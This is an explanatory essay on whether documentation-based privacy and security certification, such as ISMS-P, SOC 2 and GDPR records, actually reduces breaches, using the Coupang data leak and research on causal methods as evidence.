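# Does documentation-based certification reduce harm? Evidence from privacy and security regimes

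## How written proof of compliance is meant to prevent harm

Under documentation-based compliance, an organisation shows that it meets a rule mainly through written records, policies and reports, rather than through tests of the system itself. Much of privacy and security regulation works this way. A company that holds personal data compiles policies, logs and signed statements, and in many regimes an outside body reviews them and issues a certificate. Strictly, certification is an independent body's statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard.

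Governments and customers attach consequences to certification. Many public and private contracts in the UK require a Cyber Essentials certificate, according to the business guide *Protect your business from online threats with Cyber Essentials*. In South Korea, a valid privacy certificate can reduce a company's fine for breaking the privacy law by up to 50% at one stage of the calculation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*. The EU's AI Act applies a similar method to some AI systems.

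The people whose data these systems hold mostly care whether anyone steals it. Breaches, insurance claims and cases of identity theft are outcomes, meaning harms that someone can count, whereas a finding that an organisation followed the rules is not. The question is whether written proof of good practice leads to fewer of these harms.

### Seven forms of proof

The lightest form of written proof is a record that an organisation keeps for itself. Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to write down what personal data they process and why, and to show the record to the regulator on request. The record must include a general description of security measures only "where possible". In its *Records of Processing (Article 30) Guidance*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission treats a well-drafted record as a sign that the organisation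 is aware of its processing and has considered the purpose. That awareness is useful, but it does not by itself make the data secure.

An attestation is a formal statement that an organisation meets its requirements. In a self-attestation, the organisation makes the statement about itself. US hospitals and defence contractors have both given the government self-attestations.

Software and cloud suppliers usually show their business customers a SOC 2 report. Management describes the system and asserts that its controls (specific safeguards, such as prompt patching or a second login factor) are suitable, and a certified public accountant then gives an opinion on both (Journal of Accountancy). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked in practice. Suppliers can share the report with customers and regulators but not the general public,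 according to CPA Practice Advisor (2017). Management may also leave a subcontractor's services out of the description, which a comparison on the U.S. Department of Labor's website (2022) calls the carve-out method. The accountant's opinion separates the report from self-attestation, but customers don't always look for it. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes the firm reading a vendor's "SOC 2" with a client and finding that the vendor had put it together itself, with no auditor's opinion.

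ISO 27001 is a management system standard. It covers how an organisation identifies and handles risks, but does not set a level of security that its systems must reach. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *中小企業向けサイバーセキュリティ実践ハンドブック* (2025), a security handbook for small firms, the organisation picks a certification body, which audits it in two stages and returns for surveillance and recertification audits. South Korea's ISMS-P certificate follows the ISO 27001 model and adds privacy. Its examiners check 102 items, which the Personal Information Protection Commission's *ISMS-P* page lists by topic.

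Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, covers only five technical controls. According to the scheme's page, *Cyber Essentials*, the applicant answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an assessor marks it, and prices start at £320 plus tax. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical testing. The scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, according to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

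Two more forms of proof rely on tests. The payment-card industry's security standard requires many merchants to have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems every quarter for known weaknesses. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying products such as firewalls and smart cards. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), the vendor writes a document that defines what the evaluation will cover, gathers evidence that the product matches it, and submits both to a private laboratory, which compares the two and runs its own tests.

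| Form of proof | Who writes it | Who checks it, and how | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR record of processing | The organisation | Nobody, unless the regulator asks | The regulator |
| Self-attestation | The organisation | Nobody, as a rule | A government agency or customer |
| SOC 2 report | Management, then an accountant | The accountant tests a selection of controls | Customers, under restrictions |
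| ISO 27001 certificate | The certification body, from the organisation's documents | The body's auditors review the management system | Customers and regulators |
| Cyber Essentials certificate | The organisation answers, the assessor certifies | The assessor marks answers; Plus adds technical tests | Customers and public buyers |
| Payment-card scan | The scanning company | The scanner probes systems from outside | The merchant's bank |
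| Common Criteria certificate | The vendor supplies the evidence | A laboratory tests the product; a scheme body oversees the laboratory | Buyers, often governments |

In nearly all the regimes in the table, the organisation being assessed pays for the assessment, and where it needs an outside assessor, it usually chooses one too. Ferreira and colleagues report the criticism that Common Criteria vendors may choose whichever laboratory is cheapest, quickest or least thorough.

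### Five links between the paper and the harm

However different these forms look, anyone who relies on them to prevent harm assumes roughly the same chain of events:

1. A requirement addresses a real risk.
2. The organisation documents a safeguard that answers the requirement.
3. An assessor checks the document, or the safeguard itself.
4. The safeguard keeps working after the check.
5. The safeguard stops attackers or errors.

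With a GDPR record or a self-attestation the assessor drops out, and the chain rests on the organisation checking itself.

Removing an employee's access when they leave is a basic security safeguard, and one recent case shows how much harm can follow when it fails. Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, held an ISMS-P certificate that ran for three years from March 2024 and covered all its services. In December 2024, a software engineer who had worked on its login system left with a copy of a signing key. Coupang's servers use such a key to issue electronic passes to customers who have logged in, so anyone who has it can forge a pass for any customer without logging in. The engineer used forged passes and automated tools to read data on about 37.5 million people, according to the regulator's count reported in Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*. Coupang says in its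 *Response to the JIT Report regarding the November 2025 data incident* that the engineer kept data from only about 3,000 accounts and that nobody exploited it.

The regulator's chair blamed the Coupang data breach on poor basic management and ruled out sophisticated hacking (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*). About two-thirds of the fine was for the leak itself. On 5 November 2026, the Seoul Administrative Court rejected Coupang's suit against that part of the fine (The Korea Times, 2026, *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine*).

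ISMS-P addresses the risk in item 2.2.5, which calls for procedures to recover a leaver's equipment, withdraw accounts and access rights, and confirm the result. The item appears in slides from 11st's *TECH TALK 2023 SESSION 12* (2023), a talk at another Korean retailer. A widely used American control, in Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination*, goes a little further and calls for organisations to revoke any credentials "associated with the individual". Neither wording clearly covers a signing key, which belongs to the login system rather than to a person. Anyone who has ever been able to read the key may leave with a copy. A company could therefore meet the item on leavers in full and still leave its most dangerous credential unchanged, although ISMS-P has two further items on encryption that gave examiners other grounds to ask about keys.

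Writing a policy for revoking departing employees' access takes very little effort. Purdue cyberTAP's *IT User Access Revocation Policy* is a template with "INSERT COMPANY NAME AND LOGO HERE" at the top. It requires the human resources department to notify the network administrators and make sure a termination checklist is completed. A small firm is better off with this policy than without it, but the document looks the same whether or not anyone ever sends the notification. Coupang had a written rule that signing keys must stay inside a dedicated key management system, yet government investigators found a current developer keeping one on a laptop, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records*. The investigators also found that the company's procedures for replacing keys when staff left were insufficient.

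A good assessor would take a sample of recent leavers and compare the date each one left with the date their accounts closed. A clear deadline makes this easy. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Revocation of security access required within 24 hours of major employment change* sets one for state departments and warns them that auditors routinely look at access management. But this test covers only the accounts in the directory. Oliver Newbury, a former security chief at Barclays, told Assured Intelligence (2026) that in many organisations staff receive keys and tokens outside the main access system, and that these are not revoked automatically when the holder leaves. An organisation could therefore pass the test while a former employee's key still works.

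Many checks are weaker than that, because the assessor looks at documents about the safeguard. KISA, the Korean agency that runs ISMS-P, publishes sample evidence for the items on running and improving a management system (*정보보호 및 개인정보보호 관리체계(ISMS-P) 구축운영 TIP 증적 예시*). The samples include an annual plan, proof that staff received the plan and an internal inspection report. An organisation can produce all of these in good faith while an unauthorised person holds a working key.

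A company can also produce compliance documents in bad faith. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower in March 2026 accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Delve's chief executive denied the allegations, according to Infinity Compliance, and nobody has proved them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

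An assessor also examines only the scope, the part of an organisation or product that the audit covers. SK Telecom, a Korean mobile operator that the privacy regulator fined in 2025, held an ISMS-P certificate only for customer service areas such as its membership scheme. Scope can't explain the Coupang case, because Coupang's certificate covered every service.

Safeguards need upkeep after certification. Coupang's certificate dates from March 2024 and the engineer left nine months later, so the original examiners could not have tested whether the engineer's access was removed. In its roadmap on the disclosure of security flaws, *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도 도입 로드맵* (2026), South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) describes ISMS-P as a yearly checklist inspection and judges such checks inadequate against threats that change in real time. This problem especially affects the removal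 of access, which has to be done again every time somebody leaves. Investigators date the first misuse of Coupang's systems to April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea publishes investigation results into Coupang data breach*, so replacing one key during the roughly four months after the engineer left would have shut the engineer out before the misuse began.

A safeguard can work as designed and still not stop an attack. Closing the engineer's staff account would have made no difference, because the forged passes were for customer accounts. The gateway that should have rejected them did not check whether Coupang had issued them. The alarms did not help either. According to Digital Today, the regulator's chair told reporters that Coupang used the same threshold for abnormal traffic on pages with personal information as on ordinary product pages. The company noticed the theft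 only after customers complained about a threatening email from the attacker.

Throughout all this the certificate remained valid. As of December 2025 no company had ever lost an ISMS-P certificate.

### Compliance, correlation and causation

People who defend or attack certification often slide between three claims that need quite different evidence.

The claim that certified firms comply with the rules holds, at best, for the scope and period their certificates cover, and inspection can test it. When investigators reviewed Coupang's certification after the breach, they found that developers had access to the live key management system and that the company had not separated development from operations. Those findings came long after the 2024 examination, so they don't prove that the examiners missed anything, but they show how little a valid certificate guarantees about current practice.

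The claim that certified firms suffer fewer breaches is about a correlation, so testing it requires a comparison group. Of the 263 companies that held ISMS-P certificates in late 2025, 27 had suffered data breaches, about one in ten. Critics took this figure, together with the absence of revocations, as a sign that the scheme was a formality. The figure alone can't show whether they were right, because nobody gave the rate for similar companies without certificates. The UK government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, does make a comparison, reporting 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place. That is a large gap, but how much of it the controls explain depends on how alike the two groups were to begin with.

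The claim that certification causes fewer breaches compares a certified firm with the same firm had it never sought a certificate. Official pages make this claim casually. The Korean regulator tells companies to expect ISMS-P to reduce the risk of infringements, and according to the British business guide, certification "can lead to fewer insurance claims".

Certified firms can have fewer breaches than uncertified firms even if certification does nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that firms with a dedicated security team have a 2% chance of a breach each year and firms without one have a 10% chance. Suppose also that 80% of certified firms have such a team, against 20% of the rest. If the certificate has no effect, certified firms have a breach rate of 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%) and uncertified firms a rate of 8.4%. The certified firms' rate is 57% lower only because they are more likely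 to have a security team. Comparing the two groups could also hide a real benefit, because large companies with millions of customer records are attractive targets and are also likely to need certificates.

Certification can reduce harm only through firms that change something because of it, for example by finding a forgotten account while preparing for the audit, or by fixing a fault because the assessor will be back. A firm that already promptly removes access for staff who leave gets a certificate for what it was doing anyway, and the audit prevents nothing.

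An insurer setting prices can rely on a correlation between certification and fewer claims, but a government that wants to make certificates compulsory needs evidence that certification itself reduces harm, because it will be bringing in firms that never volunteered. In April 2026, South Korean regulators announced that ISMS-P would become mandatory for large holders of personal data, among others, and that examiners would rely more on site visits and penetration tests, according to Shin & Kim's *South Korea to Overhaul ISMS/ISMS-P Certification Framework* (2026). Even a good record among volunteers would be weak evidence of how the scheme will affect companies required to join.

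## How researchers test whether certification prevents breaches

Testing whether certification reduces breaches requires counting them, and nobody has a full count. In 2024 the US Congress's auditors criticised the national cybersecurity strategy for lacking measures of outcomes. The White House's cyber office replied that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general", according to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*. Researchers therefore use partial counts from regulators, insurers, internet scans and surveys.

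### Where the numbers come from

Many privacy laws require an organisation to notify a regulator when it loses personal data. Academic studies rely heavily on the resulting lists of reported breaches, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies that link security measures to real incidents. The UK's data protection regulator recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter, but this count excludes incidents that organisations did not discover or report (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*).

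The way incidents are categorised can also mislead researchers. Reports of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025, but the number of British organisations named on criminals' extortion sites has risen by about 50% this year. Martin notes that the regulator's ransomware category may or may not include cases where criminals steal data without locking anything. A researcher who used ransomware notifications as the outcome might therefore credit certification with a decline that is partly due to labelling.

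Insurance claims measure harm more directly, because a claim means that somebody lost money. But they cover only insured firms, and in the UK government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), 47% of businesses said they had some form of cyber cover. Insurers also resolve some incidents without a formal claim, and their published reports often omit details of their methods.

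Researchers can detect some infections even if the victim is reluctant to report them, for example when a hijacked computer starts sending spam. But a security team may clean up an infection before it does any damage, and outsiders see only the part of a network that faces the internet. The theft at Coupang relied on forged passes rather than infected computers, so this method would probably have missed it.

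Surveys pick up incidents that never reach a regulator. In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, and only 40% of those had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Most of these incidents were minor. Phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick staff) was by far the most common type, and the median cost of a firm's worst incident was £0. Surveys still miss breaches that firms never notice.

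### Why certified firms are hard to compare with the rest

The earlier example of firms with security teams involved a selection effect, a difference between certified and uncertified firms that existed before certification. In practice, selection effects are mixed with detection bias, a difference in recorded breaches because some organisations notice or report more of them. The following invented example has both. Of 2,000 firms, half are careful and have a 5% chance of a breach each year, and the other half are careless and have a 15% chance. Certification has no effect, but 80% of the careful firms certify and only 20% of the careless ones do.

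| Invented example | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 800 firms, 40 breaches | 200 firms, 10 breaches |
| Careless firms | 200 firms, 30 breaches | 800 firms, 120 breaches |
| All firms | 1,000 firms, 70 breaches (7%) | 1,000 firms, 130 breaches (13%) |
| Share of breaches detected | 90% | 50% |
| Breaches on record | 63 (6.3%) | 65 (6.5%) |

A researcher with the true counts would find 46% fewer breaches among certified firms and might recommend the certificate to everyone. With the recorded counts, the researcher would find almost no difference, which is the right answer only because two large errors cancel out.

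Detection bias could explain some patterns in real data. *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security*, by Sokol and Wang, summarises research showing that companies whose boards have a technology committee are more likely to have reported a security breach. These companies may look harder for breaches or be more open about them. Some boards may also have set up the committee because of a breach.

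Large companies attract more attackers and are also more likely to hold certificates, which biases comparisons of breach rates against certified firms. In the UK survey, 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack, compared with 42% of micro businesses. Cyber Essentials certificates were held by 35% of large businesses and 5% of all businesses. Some of the gap in breach rates may arise because large businesses detect more of their breaches, as 76% of them have a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses.

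Exposure can matter far more than a firm's security measures. Woods and Seymour describe a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Exposure may also explain a result that *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) cites, in which security investment was associated with fewer breaches at less digitalised organisations but more at highly digitalised ones.

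Another problem is reverse causation, where a breach prompts a firm to improve its security or get a certificate. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used an official survey to study 993 Israeli firms, which reported which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had handled an attack in the past year. Each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an attack, even after the researchers adjusted for size, industry and use of cloud services. They attribute this to firms adding precautions after an attack, or because they know they are attractive targets.

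### What each method can remove

Researchers have four main ways to make the comparison fairer, but none of them alone removes detection bias if certification leads a firm to notice more of its breaches.

| Method | Differences that existed before certification | Firms that certify because of a breach | Better detection caused by certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Removes those the researcher can measure | Helps only if the researcher also matches on past breaches | Remains |
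| Difference-in-differences | Removes those that stay constant | Remains a serious problem | Remains |
| Natural experiment | Removes them if the outside event is unrelated to firms' security | Removes the problem on the same condition | Remains |
| Randomised trial | Removes them, apart from chance | Removes the problem | Remains unless researchers measure both groups the same way |

Matching means pairing each certified firm with a similar uncertified one and comparing firms only within pairs. In the invented example, matching careful firms with careful firms gives a true breach rate of 5% on both sides, so the false benefit disappears. But certified careful firms would record breaches at 4.5% (90% of 5%) and uncertified careful firms at 2.5% (50% of 5%), so a worthless certificate would now look harmful. Removing one bias can make the estimate less accurate if it was offsetting another.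 Real researchers also can't see which firms are careful. They can easily match on revenue and industry, but two retailers of the same size may protect their passwords very differently.

Researchers can also compare each firm with its own past, which controls for any characteristics of the firm that don't change. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) did this for 15 organisations that adopted a new security framework, and found that incidents fell by 35% on average. A simple before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the framework's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. For example, the share of UK businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1% between the last two government surveys, so a certificate that firms obtained between them could have appeared to prevent two-thirds of ransomware attacks even if it had no effect.

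Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change among firms that did not certify. If the breach rate falls from 7% to 4% among newly certified firms, and from 13% to 11% among the others over the same period, the estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point (3 − 2). The researcher doesn't need to know why the groups differed initially. The method does depend on the assumption that, without certification, both groups' breach rates would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check this by testing whether the two rates moved together in several earlier years. A study of US hospitals that attested to their own safeguards uses these methods.

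Reverse causation can make certification look more effective than it is. Suppose that every firm has a 10% chance of a breach each year, and that some firms certify because they have just had one. Among these firms, the breach rate is 100% in the year before certification and 10% the year after, so a certificate with no effect appears to have prevented 90% of breaches. Detection bias can have the opposite effect if preparing for the audit leads a firm to install better monitoring and find breaches it would have missed.

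In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who certifies. South Korea's plan to make ISMS-P compulsory for large holders of personal data could provide one, because firms just above the legal threshold are probably much like firms just below it. American states created another natural experiment when they passed breach-disclosure laws at different times. Sokol and Wang report that Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. Identity theft was a sensible outcome to measure because people can notice it without the company telling them, whereas disclosure laws raise the number of recorded breaches.

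When no such event is available, researchers sometimes look for an instrumental variable, which changes how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with whether the firm suffers an attack. Gandal and colleagues used cybersecurity guidance that the Israeli government published in June 2017, about two years before the attacks in the survey. All 993 firms knew about the guidance, and 384 said they had fully implemented it. With size, industry and similar factors held equal, the implementers took 1.24 more precautions than the others, and the published estimates imply that their chance of an incident was about 5.8 percentage points lower. If the precautions explain that whole gap, each one lowers the chance by 4.7 points (5.8 ÷ 1.24). The plain comparison made precautions look harmful, but this method suggests that they help, although the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.09, where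 the usual cutoff is 0.05).

The precautions may not explain the whole gap. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of a vigilant firm, but vigilant firms probably also configure their systems more carefully and answer alarms faster, which a list of yes-or-no questions would miss. The calculation attributes the effects of those habits to the precautions. This could greatly inflate the most striking result, that adopting six basic precautions cuts the riskiest firms' chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Implementers were only 15 points more likely than other firms to have all six, so dividing the same 5.8-point gap by 0.154 gives 38 points. If half the gap came from general vigilance, the effect would be 19 points.

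The researchers expect their estimate to be too low, because some firms must have implemented the guidance after an attack. But vigilance biases it upward, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. The survey also counted failed attacks, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident said it had harmed them.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these arguments. A government could offer free certification to firms picked by lottery and compare them with the firms that were not picked. Random selection would spread careful firms, large firms and recent victims roughly evenly between the groups. Woods and Seymour found no randomised trial among the 18 studies they reviewed.

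A randomized trial of certification may be difficult partly because it needs so many firms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the breach rate from 10% to 8%, it needs about 3,200 firms in each group, provided that every firm offered a certificate gets one and no other firm does. That seems feasible in the UK, where firms obtain more than 37,000 basic Cyber Essentials certificates a year. But the government could hardly forbid firms in the other group to certify, and many firms offered a certificate would not get one. If the offer raised the share of certified firms by only 30 percentage points, the difference in breach rates would shrink from 2 points to 0.6, and the trial would need about 38,000 firms in each group. Researchers would also have to measure breaches the same way in both groups, perhaps by scanning all the firms' networks or hiring testers to try to break in.

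### What reviews of the evidence conclude

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, asked which security measures reduce harm and concluded that the answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". They showed that simple comparisons produce absurd results, such as higher security spending or applying updates being associated with *more* compromised systems. They propose modelling harm as the product of threat, exposure and security. Nobody can observe these directly, so researchers have to infer them from things they can measure, such as how quickly a firm applies updates. Although the evidence could not rank particular measures, Woods and Böhme found that security does help explain which organisations attackers compromise in studies that account for threat and exposure, especially when a study uses several indicators of security at once.

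Three years later, Woods and Seymour did offer a ranking, with reducing the number of systems exposed to attack first and fast patching second. They had more evidence, because most of their studies were either industry reports, which the earlier review had left out, or too recent for it to include. They also looked for results that several studies had found instead of relying on any single study.

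This is progress, but it rests on weaker designs than the ones described above. Most of the studies compare incident rates between firms that have a safeguard and firms that don't, so selection effects and differences in exposure could explain part of any result. Woods and Seymour acknowledge this but argue that correlations are still worth acting on when they agree with technical knowledge of how attacks work. That is reasonable for patching, since a patch closes a vulnerability that attackers are known to use. The Atlantic Council was less impressed and described only early efforts in the field to rank security practices by effectiveness.

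It is harder to argue from technical knowledge that certificates prevent breaches. Woods and Seymour included only studies of safeguards, procedures and technologies, and found that how well a firm implements a safeguard seems to matter more than whether it has one. Even if researchers proved that fast patching prevents breaches, they would still not know whether certification makes firms patch faster.

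## Records, impact assessments and privacy programmes under the GDPR

Since 25 May 2018 the GDPR has required almost every organisation that handles personal data in the EU to document what it does with that data. The effect of these records on harm is hard to isolate because stricter rules on consent, a general duty to report breaches and much larger fines took effect on the same day.

### What organisations have to write down

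Article 5(2) requires an organisation to follow the law's principles, such as collecting no more data than it needs, and to be able to show that it does so. Lawyers call this accountability. Article 24 also requires the organisation to adopt suitable measures, update them when necessary and be able to show that its processing follows the law. Larger companies usually respond with a privacy programme made up of policies, training, supplier contracts and written decisions that they could hand to a regulator.

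The record under Article 30 is the inventory on which the rest of the programme depends. An online shoe shop's entry for deliveries might look like this:

| What Article 30 requires | Invented entry | Problem that writing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Example Shoes and its data protection officer | Nobody is in charge of the data |
| Purpose | Delivering orders and handling returns | The marketing team also uses the addresses |
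| People and types of data | Customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and orders | The shop also collects dates of birth, which it doesn't need |
| Recipients | Courier, cloud host | A former courier still receives the file |
| Transfers outside the EU | Cloud host's support team in India | No legal safeguard covers the transfer |
| Time limit for deletion, where possible | Three years after the last order | Accounts from 2015 are still in the database |
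| Security measures, where possible | Encryption, restricted staff access | Very little, as the entry doesn't show whether either works |

An entry in a firm's record of data processing can reduce harm mainly by showing the firm that it holds or shares data without a good reason. If a shop then deletes its customer accounts from 2015, a thief who breaks in next year can't steal them. The entry also helps after a breach, because staff can quickly see whose details the stolen file contained and warn those people.

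Keeping records of processing does much less to prevent a break-in. A record for Coupang's customer accounts would have listed the same data and security measures whether or not a former engineer still had a signing key. The same is true of a stolen password or an unpatched server. The GDPR covers these risks in Article 32, which requires suitable security and a process for regularly testing it, and a firm can break that article while keeping an excellent record.

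An impact assessment under Article 35 has a better chance of preventing harm, because the organisation has to write it before the processing starts, when the design is still easy to change. The duty applies when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people, for example large-scale use of health data or large-scale monitoring of a public place. The organisation describes the system, judges whether it needs the data, assesses the risks to the people concerned and lists the measures that will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before it starts. Otherwise, no one outside the organisation has to review the assessment.

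Article 42 adds outside checks through voluntary certificates that last up to three years. A certificate covers particular processing operations rather than a whole company. It doesn't reduce the holder's legal responsibility, but regulators must take it into account when they decide on a fine. In the GDPR's first four years, there were almost no certificates to apply for. Luxembourg opened the first national scheme, GDPR-CARPA, in May 2022, and the EU's data protection regulators approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, that October. Commercial privacy seals for websites are much older and have a worse reputation. Too few Article 42 certificates have been issued, and too recently, for a useful comparison of breach rates.

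### How good the documents are

In 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked 30 public and private organisations for their Article 30 records. Some were too vague to show what the organisation did with the data, and others relied on links to internal documents that the regulator couldn't open. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network, a group of privacy regulators, ran a wider exercise in 2018 and received answers from 356 organisations in 18 countries. About a quarter of them had no programme for checking their own compliance. The true share is probably higher, because organisations with nothing to show had a reason not to reply.

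Neither exercise measured harm. A regulator could fairly easily check whether organisations with poor records later report more breaches, because it can demand the records and already receives the breach reports. However, it would need a sample of far more than 30 organisations.

There is also a shortage of empirical evidence on how organisations use impact assessments and whether they work, according to *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, a 2024 literature review by Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues. Individual cases show that an assessment can change a design. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry commissioned the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Microsoft Office. The consultancy identified eight high risks in how the software sent data about its users to Microsoft. Microsoft changed the product, and a follow-up in July 2019 found that the new desktop version no longer posed high risks.

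But that assessment was unusual because the Dutch government was a customer with some 300,000 workstations, it published the results, and the consultants captured the software's traffic instead of relying on Microsoft's description. A small firm that fills in a template about its own product lacks that leverage and may have little desire to find a problem.

### What changed after May 2018

Good causal studies of the GDPR as a whole mostly measure tracking and data collection. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites and recorded which outside technology companies each one used, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted for advertising companies,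 the group that regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that expected enforcement mattered, because websites had the same duty to keep records about every kind of supplier.

*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the company observed 12.5% fewer consumers on EU sites relative to sites outside the EU, but could follow the remaining ones for longer. Their explanation is that privacy-conscious people used to delete their cookies (small files that identify a browser), which made one person look like several short-lived visitors. Once websites had to ask for consent, these people refused tracking instead. This effect comes from the GDPR's consent rules, not from its requirement to keep records of processing.

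*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a 2024 paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, has the result closest to security. It used seven years of data from a large cloud provider and a difference-in-differences comparison of EU firms with similar American ones. It found that the GDPR led EU firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing. Storing less data should limit what a thief can take, but the study measured everything that firms stored with the provider, not just personal data, and it didn't count breaches. The fall in storage could also have several explanations. Firms might have deleted data because their new inventories showed that they didn't need it, or because they feared fines and would have deleted it without an inventory.

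**No study separates the effect of the records from that of the rest of the law.** The studies compare places or people that the GDPR covers with those that it doesn't, so they estimate the combined effect of all its duties. Comparing firms on either side of the Article 30(5) exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 staff would reveal little about the records, because a small firm loses the exemption for any processing that is more than occasional, including monthly payroll.

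### What breach-notification laws add

The economist Telang, who co-wrote *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, distinguishes rules that require precautions before anything goes wrong from rules that impose consequences afterwards. Record-keeping is a precaution, whereas a duty to disclose breaches applies afterwards and also produces data on outcomes.

The GDPR requires an organisation to tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and to tell the people affected if the risk is high. The law firm DLA Piper counted more than 160,000 notifications between May 2018 and January 2020, and the daily average rose from 247 in the first eight months to 278 in the following year. These figures are very weak evidence about security, because most of the reporting they record happened because of the law.

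The American disclosure laws offer a cleaner test. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti applied difference-in-differences to consumer complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, between 2002 and 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. The result is somewhat fragile, since an earlier version of the paper, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. It is also modest. The earlier version estimated that about 30% of known identity thefts began with a corporate breach, so a 6.1% fall in those thefts would reduce identity theft overall by only about 2%. The study may understate any benefit, however, because people who have received a letter about a breach may be more likely to report identity theft.

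The study doesn't show whether disclosure laws make firms more secure. Identity theft could fall because customers freeze their credit files after a warning, even if companies lose as much data as before. The usual argument that firms also improve is that they invest in security because they fear losing customers if they have to admit to a breach.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* tests whether customers leave a retailer after a data breach. In September 2014 the American retailer Home Depot acknowledged that criminals had stolen 56 million payment card numbers. The breach affected all its stores at once, so the study could not compare affected stores with unaffected ones. Instead, using 20 weeks of debit card sales, it compared the change at 188 stores near a Lowe's, the main rival chain, with the change at the other 114, because customers could easily switch if they had a Lowe's within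 three miles and mostly could not otherwise.

It found no sign that customers had left. The estimated effect was approximately zero for sales and a rise of about 1% for visits. But the sales estimate is imprecise. Based on its standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%, and even a 5% fall would alarm a retailer. The estimate for visits is more precise and rules out a drop of much more than 5%. The design would also miss any loss that was the same size at both groups of stores, for instance if people everywhere put off redecorating for a few weeks.

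The study concludes that disclosure laws may be ineffective, but one retailer's sales are not enough to establish that. After the breach, Home Depot warned investors about liabilities, litigation and the cost of repairs, which also give a firm a reason to improve. The study cites research by Janakiraman and colleagues on another retailer, where customers did spend less through the breached sales channel. Many of them moved to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded with time. These results make it doubtful that customers punish careless firms enough to change the firms' behaviour, but they leave open whether lawsuits and regulators do.

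### The case that privacy law produces symbolic compliance

If the effect of records is unknown, it matters whether there is good reason to expect one. Some scholars of law and organisations think there isn't. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied American workplace discrimination laws and developed the idea of symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible forms of compliance without changing the practice they describe.

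In Edelman's account, a law that bans discrimination without defining it leaves companies unsure what to do. Their lawyers and personnel managers respond with policies, training courses and grievance procedures, and other companies copy them. Eventually judges start to treat the existence of a grievance procedure as evidence that the company treats its workers fairly, so companies in effect help to decide what the law requires of them. Edelman and colleagues read 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures.

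The GDPR requires "appropriate" measures, and privacy officers, consultants and software vendors largely decide what that means in practice. In the article *Privacy Law's False Promise* and the book *Industry Unbound*, law professor Ari Waldman argues that they tend to choose measures they can document, such as impact assessments, and that regulators and courts may then accept the documents as compliance. In interviews, Waldman found that privacy staff often had little influence on the engineers who designed the products.

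Waldman plausibly explains how a company could have a full set of GDPR documents and still collect whatever data it likes. But interviews can't show how common such companies are, and Waldman did not measure breaches or other harms. Research on hospitals that bought security technology without really using it provides a better statistical test of symbolic adoption.

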